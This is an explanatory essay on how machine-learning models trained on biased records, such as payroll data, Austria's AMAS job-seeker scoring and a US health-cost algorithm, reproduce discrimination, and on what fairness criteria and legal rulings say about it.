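# How Biased Data and Predictions Perpetuate Discrimination, and What Fairness Criteria Can Do About It

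## How a model learns from unequal pay

Machine learning builds a computer program from examples instead of from rules that a programmer writes. Courts use such programs to score how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, employers use them to filter résumés, and lenders and insurers use them to judge risk. The examples come from a past in which people treated some groups worse than others, and a program that learns the patterns in its examples will learn that treatment too. If people then base decisions on the program's output, those decisions become the examples for the next program. Fairness in machine learning is the field that studies this problem and looks for remedies. It draws on computer science, statistics, law, economics and moral philosophy.

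### The pay example

Suppose equal numbers of men and women do the same work, and each person's work is worth 100 to the employer. Past employers paid the men 100 and the women 85. Somebody then builds a model from the payroll records.

A model here is a rule that turns known facts about a person into a prediction. The known facts, called features, are job title, years of experience, and gender. The label is the recorded outcome the model is trained to predict, which in this example is last year's pay. Gender is also a protected attribute, meaning that the law restricts unequal treatment based on it or that people consider such treatment wrong.

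Training is a search for the rule whose predictions are closest to the recorded labels, and developers commonly measure the gap by squaring each error and taking the average. If gender is among the features, the best rule predicts 100 for a man and 85 for a woman, which matches every record exactly. Suppose an engineer made the model predict 100 for everyone, which is what the work is worth. The model would then miss every woman's record by 15, and its average squared error would rise from 0 to 112.5 (15 squared, for half the workforce), making it the worse model by the standard used in training. Testing would not help either, because developers usually test a model on records they held back from training, and the women in those records also earned 85.

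Pay is a number, but many real systems predict a yes or a no, such as whether a borrower will repay. The share of a group that has the predicted outcome is called the group's base rate. If the label in the pay example were "earns at least 90", the base rate would be 100% among men and 0% among women, even though their work is identical.

### Two meanings of bias

Statisticians use "bias" for a systematic difference between an estimate and the quantity it is meant to estimate. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in the introduction to their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, give the example of a shop whose predicted delivery times are consistently a few hours too early. To calculate statistical bias, subtract the true value from the average estimate. The answer depends on which true value one has in mind:

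| | Model's prediction | Recorded pay | Bias as an estimate of recorded pay | Worth of the work | Bias as an estimate of worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Women | 85 | 85 | 0 | 100 | −15 |

The model's estimates are statistically unbiased for what women earn but 15 too low for what their work is worth. More payroll records would not shrink this gap, because the shortfall is in the labels. Barocas and colleagues argue more generally that when developers pick a skewed stand-in for the thing they care about, the predictions are guaranteed to be skewed with respect to that thing. Their examples include arrests as a measure of crime and sales as a measure of job performance.

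In the other, social meaning of bias, which is the usual one in public argument about algorithms, a system is biased if it produces differences between groups that people object to on moral grounds. Barocas and colleagues discuss a 2016 investigation of the neighbourhoods where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. In many US cities, white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where it was available. Amazon answered that it had designed the system around efficiency and cost, and that race was not an explicit factor. That answer addresses intent, but leaves open whether the disparity was justified or harmful. Barocas and colleagues remark that nobody would have raised a similar outcry if the system had favoured postcodes ending in an odd digit. The racial disparity is objectionable because of the history of segregation behind it, which no calculation on the delivery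 data alone could reveal.

So two people can both be right when one calls the pay model unbiased and the other calls it biased. The first is comparing its predictions with payroll records, while the second is objecting to the unequal pay in those records.

Such objections usually appeal to fairness, roughly the moral requirement that nobody should fare worse because of a protected attribute without good reason. Researchers have proposed several competing formulas for fairness, and a system can satisfy one while failing another.

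### Why an employer might pay 85

Economists and sociologists distinguish several ways the women in the example could have come to earn less. Taste-based discrimination is unequal treatment out of dislike. An employer who would rather not have women on the staff hires them only for lower pay. Statistical discrimination is treating a person according to their group's average because information about the individual is incomplete. An employer who cannot tell how long an applicant will stay, and who believes, rightly or wrongly, that women leave sooner on average, may offer every woman less, including one who would have stayed for twenty years.

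Systemic discrimination is disadvantage that builds up across many decisions and institutions, even if no single decision-maker intends it. For example, a woman can end up earning 85 because her school steered girls away from the better-paid subjects, her first employer paid her a little under the going rate, and her second employer based its offer on her previous salary.

All of these causes produce the same column of 85s on the payroll, so a model fitted to that column makes the same prediction whichever cause produced it.

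### How large the real gap is

In the United States, women who worked full time all year earned 84 cents in 2025 for every dollar earned by men who did the same, according to the Center for American Progress's *Amid Rising Costs, the Gender Wage Gap Deepens Affordability Challenges for Women* (2026). In 2024 they earned 80.9 cents, according to Marketplace's *Gender wage gap widened in 2024 for second year in a row* (2025), so on this measure the gap narrowed in 2025 after widening for two years. The US Census Bureau published the official report for 2025, *Income in the United States* (2026), on 15 September 2026.

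Another official series compares median weekly pay among full-time workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median weekly earnings were $1,204 in 2025* (2026) puts women's median at 82.1% of men's in 2025, or $1,089 against $1,326. USAFacts' *What is the gender pay gap in the US?* (2026) gives medians of $1,135 and $1,359 for the third quarter of 2026, or about 84 cents on the dollar. The Bureau of Labor Statistics figure for the previous quarter was 82.0%, so a change of a point or two between quarters probably matters little. The long-term change is clearer, since women earned 62 cents for each dollar men earned when the series began in early 1979.

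In the European Union, women's gross hourly earnings were on average 11.1% below men's in the latest data from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, according to the European Commission's *Commission calls for equal pay rules to become a reality* (2026). *Cost of pay gap in the EU* (Yanatma, 2026) gives national gaps ranging from −0.8% in Luxembourg, where women earn slightly more than men, to 18.8% in Estonia.

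The American 16% and the European 11.1% measure different things, so they don't show that Europe is more equal by five points. The American figures compare full-time workers' median earnings over a year or a week. The European figure, as Eurostat (2026) defines it, is the difference between men's and women's average gross hourly earnings as a percentage of men's. Hourly figures leave out the effect of working fewer hours, and *Overschooled and underpaid* (Urzi Brancati, 2026) notes that the EU gap is larger when measured over weeks, months or years. Even a single agency can publish two figures for the same year. The US Census Bureau's *Equal Pay Day* (2026) gives 83% for 2024, using a different survey from the one behind the 80.9%. Elise Gould, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute in Washington, told Marketplace that the various measures are "all correct" and may describe slightly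 different things.

These are all raw gaps, which Eurostat calls "unadjusted". They compare all the men in the data with all the women, whatever jobs they do. Therefore, as Eurostat's *Gender pay gaps in the European Union* (2022) explains, a raw gap can come from unequal pay for equal work, from differences in the average characteristics of working men and women, or from both.

The raw pay gap can differ widely from the gap adjusted for occupation. Suppose there are two jobs, one paying 110 and the other 60, and each pays men and women the same. If 80% of men but only 50% of women hold the better-paid job, men average 100 (0.8 × 110 + 0.2 × 60) and women average 85 (0.5 × 110 + 0.5 × 60). The raw gap is 15, as in the original example, but the gap adjusted for occupation is zero. In the original example, men and women do identical work, so the same adjustment leaves the full gap of 15.

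To adjust for occupation and hours in real data, analysts compare men and women in the same occupation who work similar hours, or estimate the effects of occupation, hours and gender together and see how much of the gap is still associated with gender. Some gap usually remains. A fact sheet from the Institute for Women's Policy Research (IWPR, 2026) compares full-time workers within detailed occupations. This is only a rough adjustment, because "full-time" means 35 hours or more, so a 35-hour week and a 60-hour week count alike. Women earned less than men in all 20 of the occupations that employ the most men. They earned 94.5% of what men did among software developers and 77.3% among medical and health services managers.

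An adjusted pay gap also means little until one knows what the analyst adjusted for. The Economic Policy Institute put the American hourly gap at 18.6% in 2025, up from 18% in 2024, after controlling for race, ethnicity, education, age, marital status and geography, according to *Pay Gap Between Women and Men Widened Last Year, Says Analysis* (Hardy, 2026). Those controls do not include occupation. The adjusted figure is larger than the raw gap in annual earnings, which narrowed over the same year. Adjustment can also widen a gap. In the EU, more women than men now graduate from university, so comparing women with equally educated men removes an advantage that was holding the raw gap down.

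The European Parliament (2026) states that objective, observable factors cannot explain a significant share of the EU gap. This unexplained share does not measure discrimination directly, because it may include relevant differences that the data do not record and it excludes any discrimination that kept women out of better-paid occupations. Whether an adjusted gap is the right measure is therefore partly a moral question. The invented gap of 15 is close in size to the American one, but it consists entirely of unequal pay for equal work, which none of these official figures isolates.

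### Once round the loop

Barocas and colleagues describe machine learning as a loop with four stages, and the pay example passes through each of them.

The first stage is measurement, in which someone reduces the state of the world to rows and columns. The payroll has a column for pay but none for what the work was worth, so the table includes the 85 and omits the 100. In the learning stage, the training procedure turns the table into a model that predicts 85 for a woman. So far the model only describes what past employers did. In the action stage, an employer looks up the prediction for a new applicant and offers her 85. In the feedback stage, her contract enters the payroll as a new record of a woman earning 85, and the next model trains on it.

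The feedback stage is less simple than this makes it look, because a decision can affect later data by several routes. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sorted the routes by the part of the process that the decision changes, and checked their scheme against 27 papers. They arrived at five kinds:

- **Sampling feedback** changes who comes forward: women who hear about the low offers stop applying.
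- **Individual feedback** changes the person: an employee whom the firm pays less and trains less ends up with fewer skills.
- **Feature feedback** changes the recorded facts about a person who has not changed: this year's low pay becomes next year's "previous salary".
- **Model feedback** changes which cases reach the training data: an employer learns how well people work only from those it hired.
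- **Outcome feedback** changes the outcome before anyone records it: a lender expects a default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

The basic pay example is an extreme form of outcome feedback. The lender's interest rate only makes the borrower somewhat more likely to default, whereas the employer's decision to pay 85 is itself the recorded outcome. Several kinds of feedback can occur at once. If the model also uses previous salary as a feature, the same decision also becomes an input to later predictions.

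Pagan and colleagues also link each kind of feedback to the harm it can do. Sampling and model feedback affect whether the people in the data resemble the population. Feature and outcome feedback affect how well the records reflect what they are meant to measure. Better records are less help in detecting individual feedback, because the data may be accurate about people whom earlier unfair decisions have changed. The paper calls some loops adversarial, meaning that people respond to the decision rule strategically, though not necessarily with malice. For example, students may pay for test preparation that raises their scores but not their ability.

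Pagan and colleagues conclude that feedback can perpetuate, reinforce or even reduce a bias. It can also create a disparity that did not exist at the start. In one of their simulations, a platform had 1,000 users, split almost evenly between two groups, and one group was on average more interested in a certain item. Users left if the platform did not recommend the item to them, and newcomers replaced them in proportion to the groups' current shares. After 10,000 steps, the less interested group had fallen from 504 users to 89, and it stayed at that size.

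## Describing a pay gap and setting pay by it

In the pay example, the model that best fits the payroll predicts pay of 100, minus 15 if the employee is a woman. The minus 15 is a coefficient, the amount by which a prediction changes when one feature changes and the others stay the same. People can use that number to describe what employers have paid women, to forecast what a particular woman will probably earn, or to decide what to offer her.

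The coefficient correctly describes the pay gap, and an auditor looking for discrimination needs it. She compares men and women with the same job title and experience and finds a difference of 15, which she can do only if the records include gender. If someone deleted that column, the best model would predict 92.5 for everybody (halfway between 100 and 85, since the example has equal numbers of men and women). The output would no longer show the difference, but the firm would still be paying women 15 less. The auditor can also use the coefficient to calculate the cost of a remedy. At a firm with 40 women, raising them all to the men's rate would cost 40 × 15 = 600 each pay period.

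The forecast is less reliable because it depends on employers continuing to pay as they did. If they do, a woman working out how large a mortgage she can afford can reasonably assume pay of 85. But if a fifth of employers start paying equally, women's average pay rises to 88 (0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 100), and the model underestimates the pay of every woman at those firms by 15. She could not have predicted this change from the payroll, which contains no information about why employers paid what they did.

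An employer can't decide what to offer her from the coefficient alone; he also needs a principle about pay. If people should get what their work is worth, he should offer her 100. If he wants to pay each person as little as she will accept, it helps him to know that other firms pay women 85, but equal-pay laws exist largely to stop employers from acting on that principle. An employer who copies 85 into the contract without considering the matter repeats the old discrimination, whether he means to or not.

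Austria's public employment service, the AMS (Arbeitsmarktservice), also went from describing a disparity to basing decisions on it when it built a system to score unemployed people.

### A score for every job seeker

The AMS began work in 2016 on AMAS, whose German name means "labour market opportunities assistance system". It was meant to help advisers judge a client's chances of finding a job. A contractor, Synthesis Forschung, built the statistical model, and *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) describes the method.

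Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), later listed the model's ten inputs: age group, gender, nationality group, education, health impairment, care duties, occupational group, earlier career, the regional labour market, and how long the person's case had been open. The model did not include motivation, debt, addiction or housing. In written answers about the system, the AMS said the data came mainly from job seekers and from employers, when they registered staff for social insurance.

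Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, pieced together how the scoring worked from official documents. Each characteristic had a coefficient. The program added up those that applied to a person and converted the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. It made a short-term and a long-term forecast, and the two together put the person in one of three groups:

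| Group | Forecast | Planned help |
|---|---|---|
| A, high chances | More than 66% chance of at least 90 days' work within 7 months | Less support, since these people would probably find work anyway |
| B, medium chances | Everyone else | Most of the support |
| C, low chances | Less than 25% chance of at least 180 days' work within 24 months | Less support from the AMS, and referral to an outside provider |

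The AMS had 96 versions of the model, with separate ones for each forecast, for four populations of job seekers and for twelve points in a spell of unemployment. It released only two of them, according to *Austria's employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem* (Kayser-Bril, 2019).

In the version that caused the controversy, being a woman lowered the sum by 0.14. Care duties, such as looking after children, lowered it further for women but not for men. The head of the AMS defended this on empirical grounds, saying that care duties had made very little difference to men's job prospects.

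A lower score sometimes meant more help. Deducting 0.14 cuts a person's odds of finding work by about 13%, which lowers their probability by roughly three percentage points in the middle of the scale. A man with a 67% short-term chance lands in group A, while a woman identical in every other respect scores about 64% and lands in group B, where she can expect more support than he gets. Near the bottom cut-off, the same deduction would harm her. If the long-term model also took off 0.14, a man with a 26% chance would stay in group B, but an otherwise identical woman, at about 23%, would drop into group C. Whether the coefficient hurts women therefore depends on what the agency does at each cut-off, not just on the coefficient's sign.

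Accounts differ on how much group C stood to lose. Allhutter and colleagues describe a plan to spend less on these clients because, in the agency's experience, expensive programmes did little for their chances of being hired. In a text for clients, the AMS said outside providers would give people with low chances more intensive individual attention and free advisers' time for those with medium chances. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, drawing on court documents from 2025, reports that group C kept access to 90–95% of support measures but not to expensive specialised training. This is milder than critics had feared, but some of these people may have needed exactly that training.

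### The "harsh reality" defence

The AMS argued that the model merely captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market. If employers were less likely to hire women, an accurate forecast had to be lower for women. Verfassungsblog's *Können Algorithmen diskriminieren* ("Can Algorithms Discriminate?") sets out a good argument for this view, which is that an agency that ignores discrimination against a group cannot support that group properly. A model without gender would overstate the chances of women whom employers were turning away, and the agency might conclude that they needed no help. The same article also gives the critics' answer that an algorithm which reproduces a discriminatory reality is itself discriminatory.

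The defence is unconvincing because in group C a lower score brought less help. The AMS was treating women's poor prospects there as a reason to spend less on them, and an accurate forecast cannot justify that. The defence would have been convincing if a lower score had always brought more help, because the AMS would then have been using the pattern as an auditor does, to find the people whom the market treats badly. Allhutter and colleagues also feared that withholding help would make the low forecasts come true.

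Johannes Kopf, the head of the AMS, made two better arguments, both about decisions. He wrote that the agency was committed to spending half its resources on women, and that women were underrepresented in group C. But Allhutter and colleagues, citing the mathematician Paola Lopez, report that the AMS had recently dropped this equal-funding policy.

Kopf also pointed out that advisers could overrule the score. Catherine Barnard, a Cambridge specialist in discrimination law, told Kayser-Bril that this discretion "would be no defense" under the EU directive on equal treatment of men and women at work. The AMS maintained that it complied with all anti-discrimination rules.

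Austria's Ombudsman Board reported that advisers' own assessments of job seekers, which the score was supposed to improve on, tended to be more pessimistic than the software's. The AMS took this as a point in the software's favour, but Allhutter and colleagues suggest that the advisers may have been more careful not to overlook someone at risk of long-term unemployment.

### Five years in the courts

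The AMS tested the system from November 2018 and planned to make it compulsory for advisers on 1 January 2021. On 16 August 2020, Austria's data protection authority banned the system from 1 January unless the AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's summary of the decision, the authority had two main grounds. A public body needs specific permission in law for such processing, and the general statute governing the AMS didn't provide it. The authority also considered the score an automated decision about an individual, which Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts. Advisers formally made the final decision, but only under internal guidelines, and nothing ruled out that some would simply adopt the score.

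The Federal Administrative Court sided with the AMS on 18 December 2020 and annulled the ban. On 21 December 2023 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof set that judgment aside and sent the case back to the lower court. Earlier that month, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the European Court of Justice had ruled that calculating a score can itself count as an automated decision if the score plays a decisive role in the decision that follows.

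On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court sided with the AMS again. According to PPC Land, the judges found that advisers had a real say because they had to interview each client before judging the client's chances, they could correct the score, and the software could not overwrite their corrections. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) describes the ruling as supporting continued use of the tool, but the tool no longer existed. The AMS had deleted everything in the autumn of 2020 because the ban also covered storing and processing the data. According to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, Kopf put the loss at about €2.5 million and said the AMS would not revive the project.

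The litigation was about data protection, so it never settled whether marking women down was sex discrimination. The agency's current rules reflect more awareness of the issue. AMS's *BRL Betreuungsvereinbarung* (2025), a guideline for advisers drawing up support agreements with clients, says they should do more than notice structural differences between women's and men's job chances.

### A test on young people in Vienna

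Outside researchers still tested a reconstruction after the deletion. Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, used a survey of people who registered as job seekers in Vienna between April and September 2014, linked to their employment records. They scored the 678 who were under 25 with the coefficients that the AMS had published for young adults. In this version, being a woman raised the sum by 0.20 instead of lowering it. Care duties lowered it by 1.05, again only for women.

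The researchers held back 30% of the sample, about 200 people, for testing. The model predicted the outcome correctly for 67% of them. This is a poor result because around two thirds of the sample did not find work by the short-term definition, so a rule that predicted failure for everyone would have done about as well. Only half of the people whom the model placed in group A found work, compared with 73% in the system's documentation.

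Young women in the test sample found work more often than young men by 9 percentage points, while the model placed them in group A more often by 19 points. Among those who did not find work, the share wrongly placed in group A was also 19 points higher for women. These mistakes matter because group A was not a priority for support. The complaint in 2019 was that the system underrated women's job prospects, but for this age group it overrated them, which would also have harmed women who needed help.

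The "harsh reality" defence is weak here, because the model turned a 9-point difference into a 19-point one. A cut-off can widen a difference like this even when the forecasts are reasonable. If most women had chances between 60% and 70%, and most men between 55% and 65%, a cut-off of 66% would select many women and hardly any men. Something like this seems to have happened, since the published figures imply that the model put roughly 21% of the women and 2% of the men in group A. When Achterhold and colleagues trained a new model on the same survey, it widened the difference to 30 points.

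However, only about 20 people in the test sample were placed in group A, about ten of them by mistake. Allhutter and colleagues note that the AMS had said people under 25 would keep full support whichever group they were in, so the harm is also partly hypothetical. The measure of success was crude, since 90 days of work was enough to count. Achterhold and colleagues point out that women may have looked more employable because they took more short-term jobs.

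Achterhold and colleagues also tried to repair the model. One method adjusted its predictions separately for men and women to bring their error rates closer together. The gap between men and women in wrongful placements in group A shrank from 19 percentage points to 4. But among everyone who did not find work, the share wrongly placed in group A rose from 7% to 11%. The researchers considered the overall loss of performance tolerable, but job seekers who lost support because of it might disagree.

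### A true average in the US Supreme Court

AMAS's forecasts were often wrong, but more accurate ones might not have removed the problem. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court considered the undisputed generalisation that women, on average, live longer than men.

The department's pension plan paid retired men and women the same monthly amount. Women live longer on average, so their pensions cost more, and the department deducted 14.84% more from women's wages than from men's to cover the difference. One woman had contributed $18,171, including interest, while a man in her position would have contributed $15,844. Marie Manhart and other employees sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids sex discrimination in employment.

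The Court accepted that women live longer than men on average but still ruled the higher deductions unlawful. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that the statute protects individuals. Many women die younger than the average man, and they had paid extra for years of retirement they would never have. "Even a true generalization about the class", he wrote, was not reason enough to treat such a woman differently. The Court also rejected the department's argument that the surcharge was based on longevity rather than sex, because the department had used only sex to predict longevity.

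The department also argued that with equal deductions men would subsidise women. Stevens answered that some people always subsidise others in insurance, as the healthy do when they pay towards the care of the sick, and that nobody thinks this unfair. Chief Justice Warren Burger dissented, arguing that an employer has to rely on averages because it cannot know how long any particular employee will live, and that sex is a reliable guide to those averages.

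A pension fund does need averages, as Burger said, but it can use them without charging women more. The Court expressly left employers free to consider the make-up of their workforce when estimating what a plan would cost. The department had about 10,000 male and 2,000 female employees. If men paid 100 and women 114.84, and everybody earned the same wage, charging everyone about 102.5 would have raised the same amount. The department would still have used the mortality tables to calculate the total.

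### Build the map first, adjust afterwards

That solution suits people who think fairness has no place in a statistical model. On their view one should build the most accurate model possible, using gender or race if they help, and deal with unwelcome consequences when making decisions. Forbidding a predictive feature, they argue, either makes the model worse or achieves nothing, because other features carry much the same information. It also hides the cost of being fair. A lender that wants to lend more in poor neighbourhoods should estimate the risk honestly and subsidise the loans openly, instead of throwing away data and pretending that the risk is lower. Anyone who works moral aims into the estimate itself ends up with a deliberately inaccurate map and can no longer see what is being traded for what. (One compromise would let gender affect a decision only through permitted variables,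 such as income.)

This method is sound for the auditor. It also works for pensions, because the department's deductions had no effect on how long women lived, so the mortality tables would be equally accurate whatever the department charged.

Pay is different because the employer sets it. If the employer pays whatever the model predicts, a prediction of 85 comes true, and so would a prediction of 100. Both predictions would be perfectly accurate, so accuracy gives the employer no reason to prefer either. *Algorithmic fairness and the situated dynamics of justice* makes a broader case for considering how predictions affect outcomes. It argues that researchers have concentrated on defining an ideally fair end state, when they should also judge the path a system takes once people start using it.

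A model could instead forecast what would happen under each possible decision. For AMAS, this would mean estimating each person's chance of finding work with training and without it, so that the agency could offer training to the people it would help most. Such a model would have suited the agency's purpose much better than the one it built, but the AMS could not simply have built it from its existing records. Achterhold and colleagues explain that AMAS was trained on data about people whom advisers had already decided to help or not to help, so its score is the chance of finding work if advisers carry on as before. To learn how people do without support, the agency would have to withhold it from some of them, which the researchers consider unethical. Looking only at those whom advisers had left without support would also be misleading, because advisers had not chosen them at random.

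Adjusting afterwards also relies on somebody making the adjustment and sticking to it. At the AMS, the adjustment was the promise to spend half the money on women, and a promise like that can lapse while the coefficient stays in the software.

A pension fund has to use some average because nobody knows when a given employee will die. An employer, however, can learn a good deal about an applicant's work by looking at it, and having an accurate, free group average doesn't excuse him from making that effort.

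The philosopher Jessie Munton gives a different reason for caution in *Beyond Accuracy* (2019). She argues that people who believe an accurate statistic about a group can still misjudge how far it can be projected, that is, extended to cases nobody has observed yet. When people learn a statistic, they also form an idea, often without noticing, of the circumstances in which it would continue to hold, and that idea can be wrong.

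In the pay example, the fact that women earn 85 depends on what employers do, so it doesn't hold at a firm that pays them 100. Someone may correctly believe the figure but tacitly assume that it reflects something about the women and would hold at any firm. Munton's point doesn't depend on the subject being sensitive, since someone could make the same mistake in reasoning with a statistic about commuting times. Her argument therefore applies even to a defender of accurate maps who cares only about the truth, because a map is a poor guide if its readers will apply it in the wrong places.

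Correcting the mistake may not be enough. An employer could understand that the 85 is due to other employers' behaviour and still offer 85. Deborah Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, addresses this difference between belief and action in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She argues that if a score is equally accurate for two groups, it means the same thing for a member of either, and this is relevant to what one should believe about a person. But fairness is usually a matter of how one treats people, and a belief alone doesn't determine that. One also has to consider what happens if the belief is wrong, and to whom.

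AMAS could lead the agency to make two kinds of mistake. The agency could waste some money training somebody who would have found a job anyway, or it could turn away somebody who needed the training and may then be out of work for much longer. Two officials could agree that a woman has a 70% chance of finding work and still disagree about whether to help her, because one worries more about the budget and the other about the three in ten like her who will not find a job.

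## How discrimination enters the records and survives when gender is removed

The payroll in the pay example accurately records what people were paid, but as a measure of what their work was worth, it understates women's work and not men's. This is label bias, which occurs when a recorded outcome understates or overstates what it is used to measure, more for one group than for another.

Discrimination can also reach the training data through choices people make when they build a model. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, identify these choices as which outcome the model should predict, which facts about each person it may use, and how to train it, including on which past cases. The training procedure then looks for the best fit without adding prejudice.

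### Labels that record earlier decisions

A firm that wants to hire good workers has no direct measure of who is a good worker, so an engineer in a hurry will train a model on records of whom the firm hired, whom it promoted or how managers scored people in annual reviews. The model then predicts what the managers would have decided, so if they passed over women, its predictions will also disadvantage women.

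In the 1980s, a British medical school selected students with a program built from the admission files of earlier years, when its staff had made the choices (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020, *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*). Those staff had been biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced their bias. The British Medical Journal remarked that the program had added no prejudice of its own and only reproduced what was there before.

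In the best-known recent case, Amazon scrapped a recruiting tool that favoured men for technical jobs, Reuters reported in October 2018. Kleinberg and colleagues describe an imaginary firm that has more applications than it can read, so it builds a program to rank them by predicting whom its managers would hire, based on their past choices. The program picks mostly men. The firm could take this as evidence that its managers' choices were biased and train a new model to predict something that depends less on their opinions, such as how much employees produce. Or it could drop the program and let the managers choose again, as press accounts suggest Amazon did. Kleinberg and colleagues think dropping the program may be less helpful, because the managers' choices biased it.

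The better response is harder than it sounds, however. Cowgill and Tucker (2019) point out in *Economics, Fairness and Algorithmic Bias* that in white-collar and creative jobs it is often unclear what an employer should maximise, let alone how to measure it.

Cowgill and Tucker also argue that a model trained on biased data can be less biased than the people who produced the data, particularly if those people were inconsistent. Suppose a manager usually turns women down, but on busy days hires some he would normally have rejected. Those hires act as a small, accidental experiment. If the firm records how well the women work and trains a model on that, the model may recommend more women than he would. A model trained on his hiring decisions would still prefer men, so this only works because the firm has a record of performance that his prejudice did not shape.

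### Measures that stand in for something else

Even a label that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion can understate one group's work. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a data-entry firm that measures productivity by hours at the desk instead of by how much each employee enters, on the grounds that an unused computer is a wasted resource. A woman who leaves on time to collect her children then looks less productive, no matter how fast she types.

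The most detailed study of a poor stand-in comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers there use commercial software to find patients with complex needs for programmes that give them extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one tool at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

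The software did not use race. It used the previous year's insurance claims to predict each patient's costs the next year, and the hospital treated predicted cost as a measure of need. The cost forecasts were good. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, they had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

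Both findings can be true because the health system spent, on average, $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, so lack of cover does not explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other obstacles, such as transport, work and childcare, as well as discrimination by doctors and Black patients' lower trust in the health system. They cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when randomly assigned to a Black doctor.

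Counting illnesses has a weakness too, because people who seldom see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses. But blood pressure, blood sugar and other test results also showed that Black patients were sicker at a given score.

To see how many places this had cost Black patients, the researchers simulated a different selection. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No hospital could have matched that figure in practice, since the swaps relied on knowing how ill each patient turned out to be. A more realistic test was to train new models that differed only in their label:

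| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share. The model became worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones, which was the programme's purpose. The software's manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost. Predicting this label reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. Adding race to the original model would have helped very little, because its cost forecasts were already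 about right for both groups.

Doctors had the final say over enrolment, but their choices barely raised the share of Black patients in the programme. That share was 19.2%, compared with 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health in each score band had been chosen. Administrative rules also affected who could join, so the doctors may not be solely responsible. Still, the result is discouraging for organisations, such as the Austrian employment service, that offer human discretion as a safeguard against a biased score.

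### Few records, or poor ones

Some people barely appear in the data. Boston's Street Bump app used the sensors in residents' smartphones to detect potholes and report them to the city. Kate Crawford, a researcher cited by Barocas and colleagues, observed that the reports reflected smartphone ownership, which was higher in wealthy districts than in poor ones or those with many elderly residents. A repair crew that relied on the app would have favoured the wealthy districts.

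Records can also omit details that would help some people. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine an employer that looks up the rankings of four-year colleges but not of two-year colleges, which Black students are more likely to attend. Its model can distinguish strong four-year colleges from weak ones but can't do the same for two-year colleges. If the employer also records which high school applicants attended but not how they did there, the model gives someone who excelled at a bad school the same prediction as an average student from that school. Both are examples of statistical discrimination, which the employer could reduce by collecting more information.

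Having few records also makes estimates less precise. The uncertainty in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of records. If a firm has records on 10,000 men and 100 women, and output varies as much among the women as among the men, the average for women is ten times as uncertain. Stucchio (2016), in a blog post disputing that algorithms must inherit human prejudice, points out that such errors can go in either direction. Chance is as likely to make those 100 women look more productive than they are as it is to make them look less productive.

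Chance can cause errors in a small set of records, but the errors often have other causes. If a workplace is hostile to women, the few who join may produce less than they would elsewhere, and a larger sample from the same firm would show the same shortfall. Firms also have no performance records for the people they rejected.

### Deleting the gender column

Training the model without gender closes the gap in predictions in the basic pay example, but only because the men and women there have identical records apart from their pay. Real records contain many proxies, which are features that carry information about a protected attribute.

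Suppose that 60% of women and 10% of men have had a spell of part-time work, and that it makes no difference to the value of their work now. The model has access to the spell but not to gender. With 100 women and 100 men, the records look like this:

| | Women, each paid 85 | Men, each paid 100 | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time spell | 60 | 10 | 87.1 |
| No spell | 40 | 90 | 95.4 |

The average of each row minimizes squared error, so the model predicts 87.1 for people with a spell ((60 × 85 + 10 × 100) / 70) and 95.4 for people without one. The average prediction is 90.44 for women and 94.56 for men. Deleting gender reduces the gap from 15 to 4.1 but does not eliminate it.

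A woman who never worked part-time goes from 85 to 95.4, while a woman who did gains only about two points. The ten men with a part-time spell fall from 100 to 87.1 because their records resemble those of underpaid women. If an employer set pay by these predictions, the discrimination would become harder to detect. An auditor who compared men and women with the same work history would find no difference, and might conclude that the firm simply pays less to people who have worked part-time.

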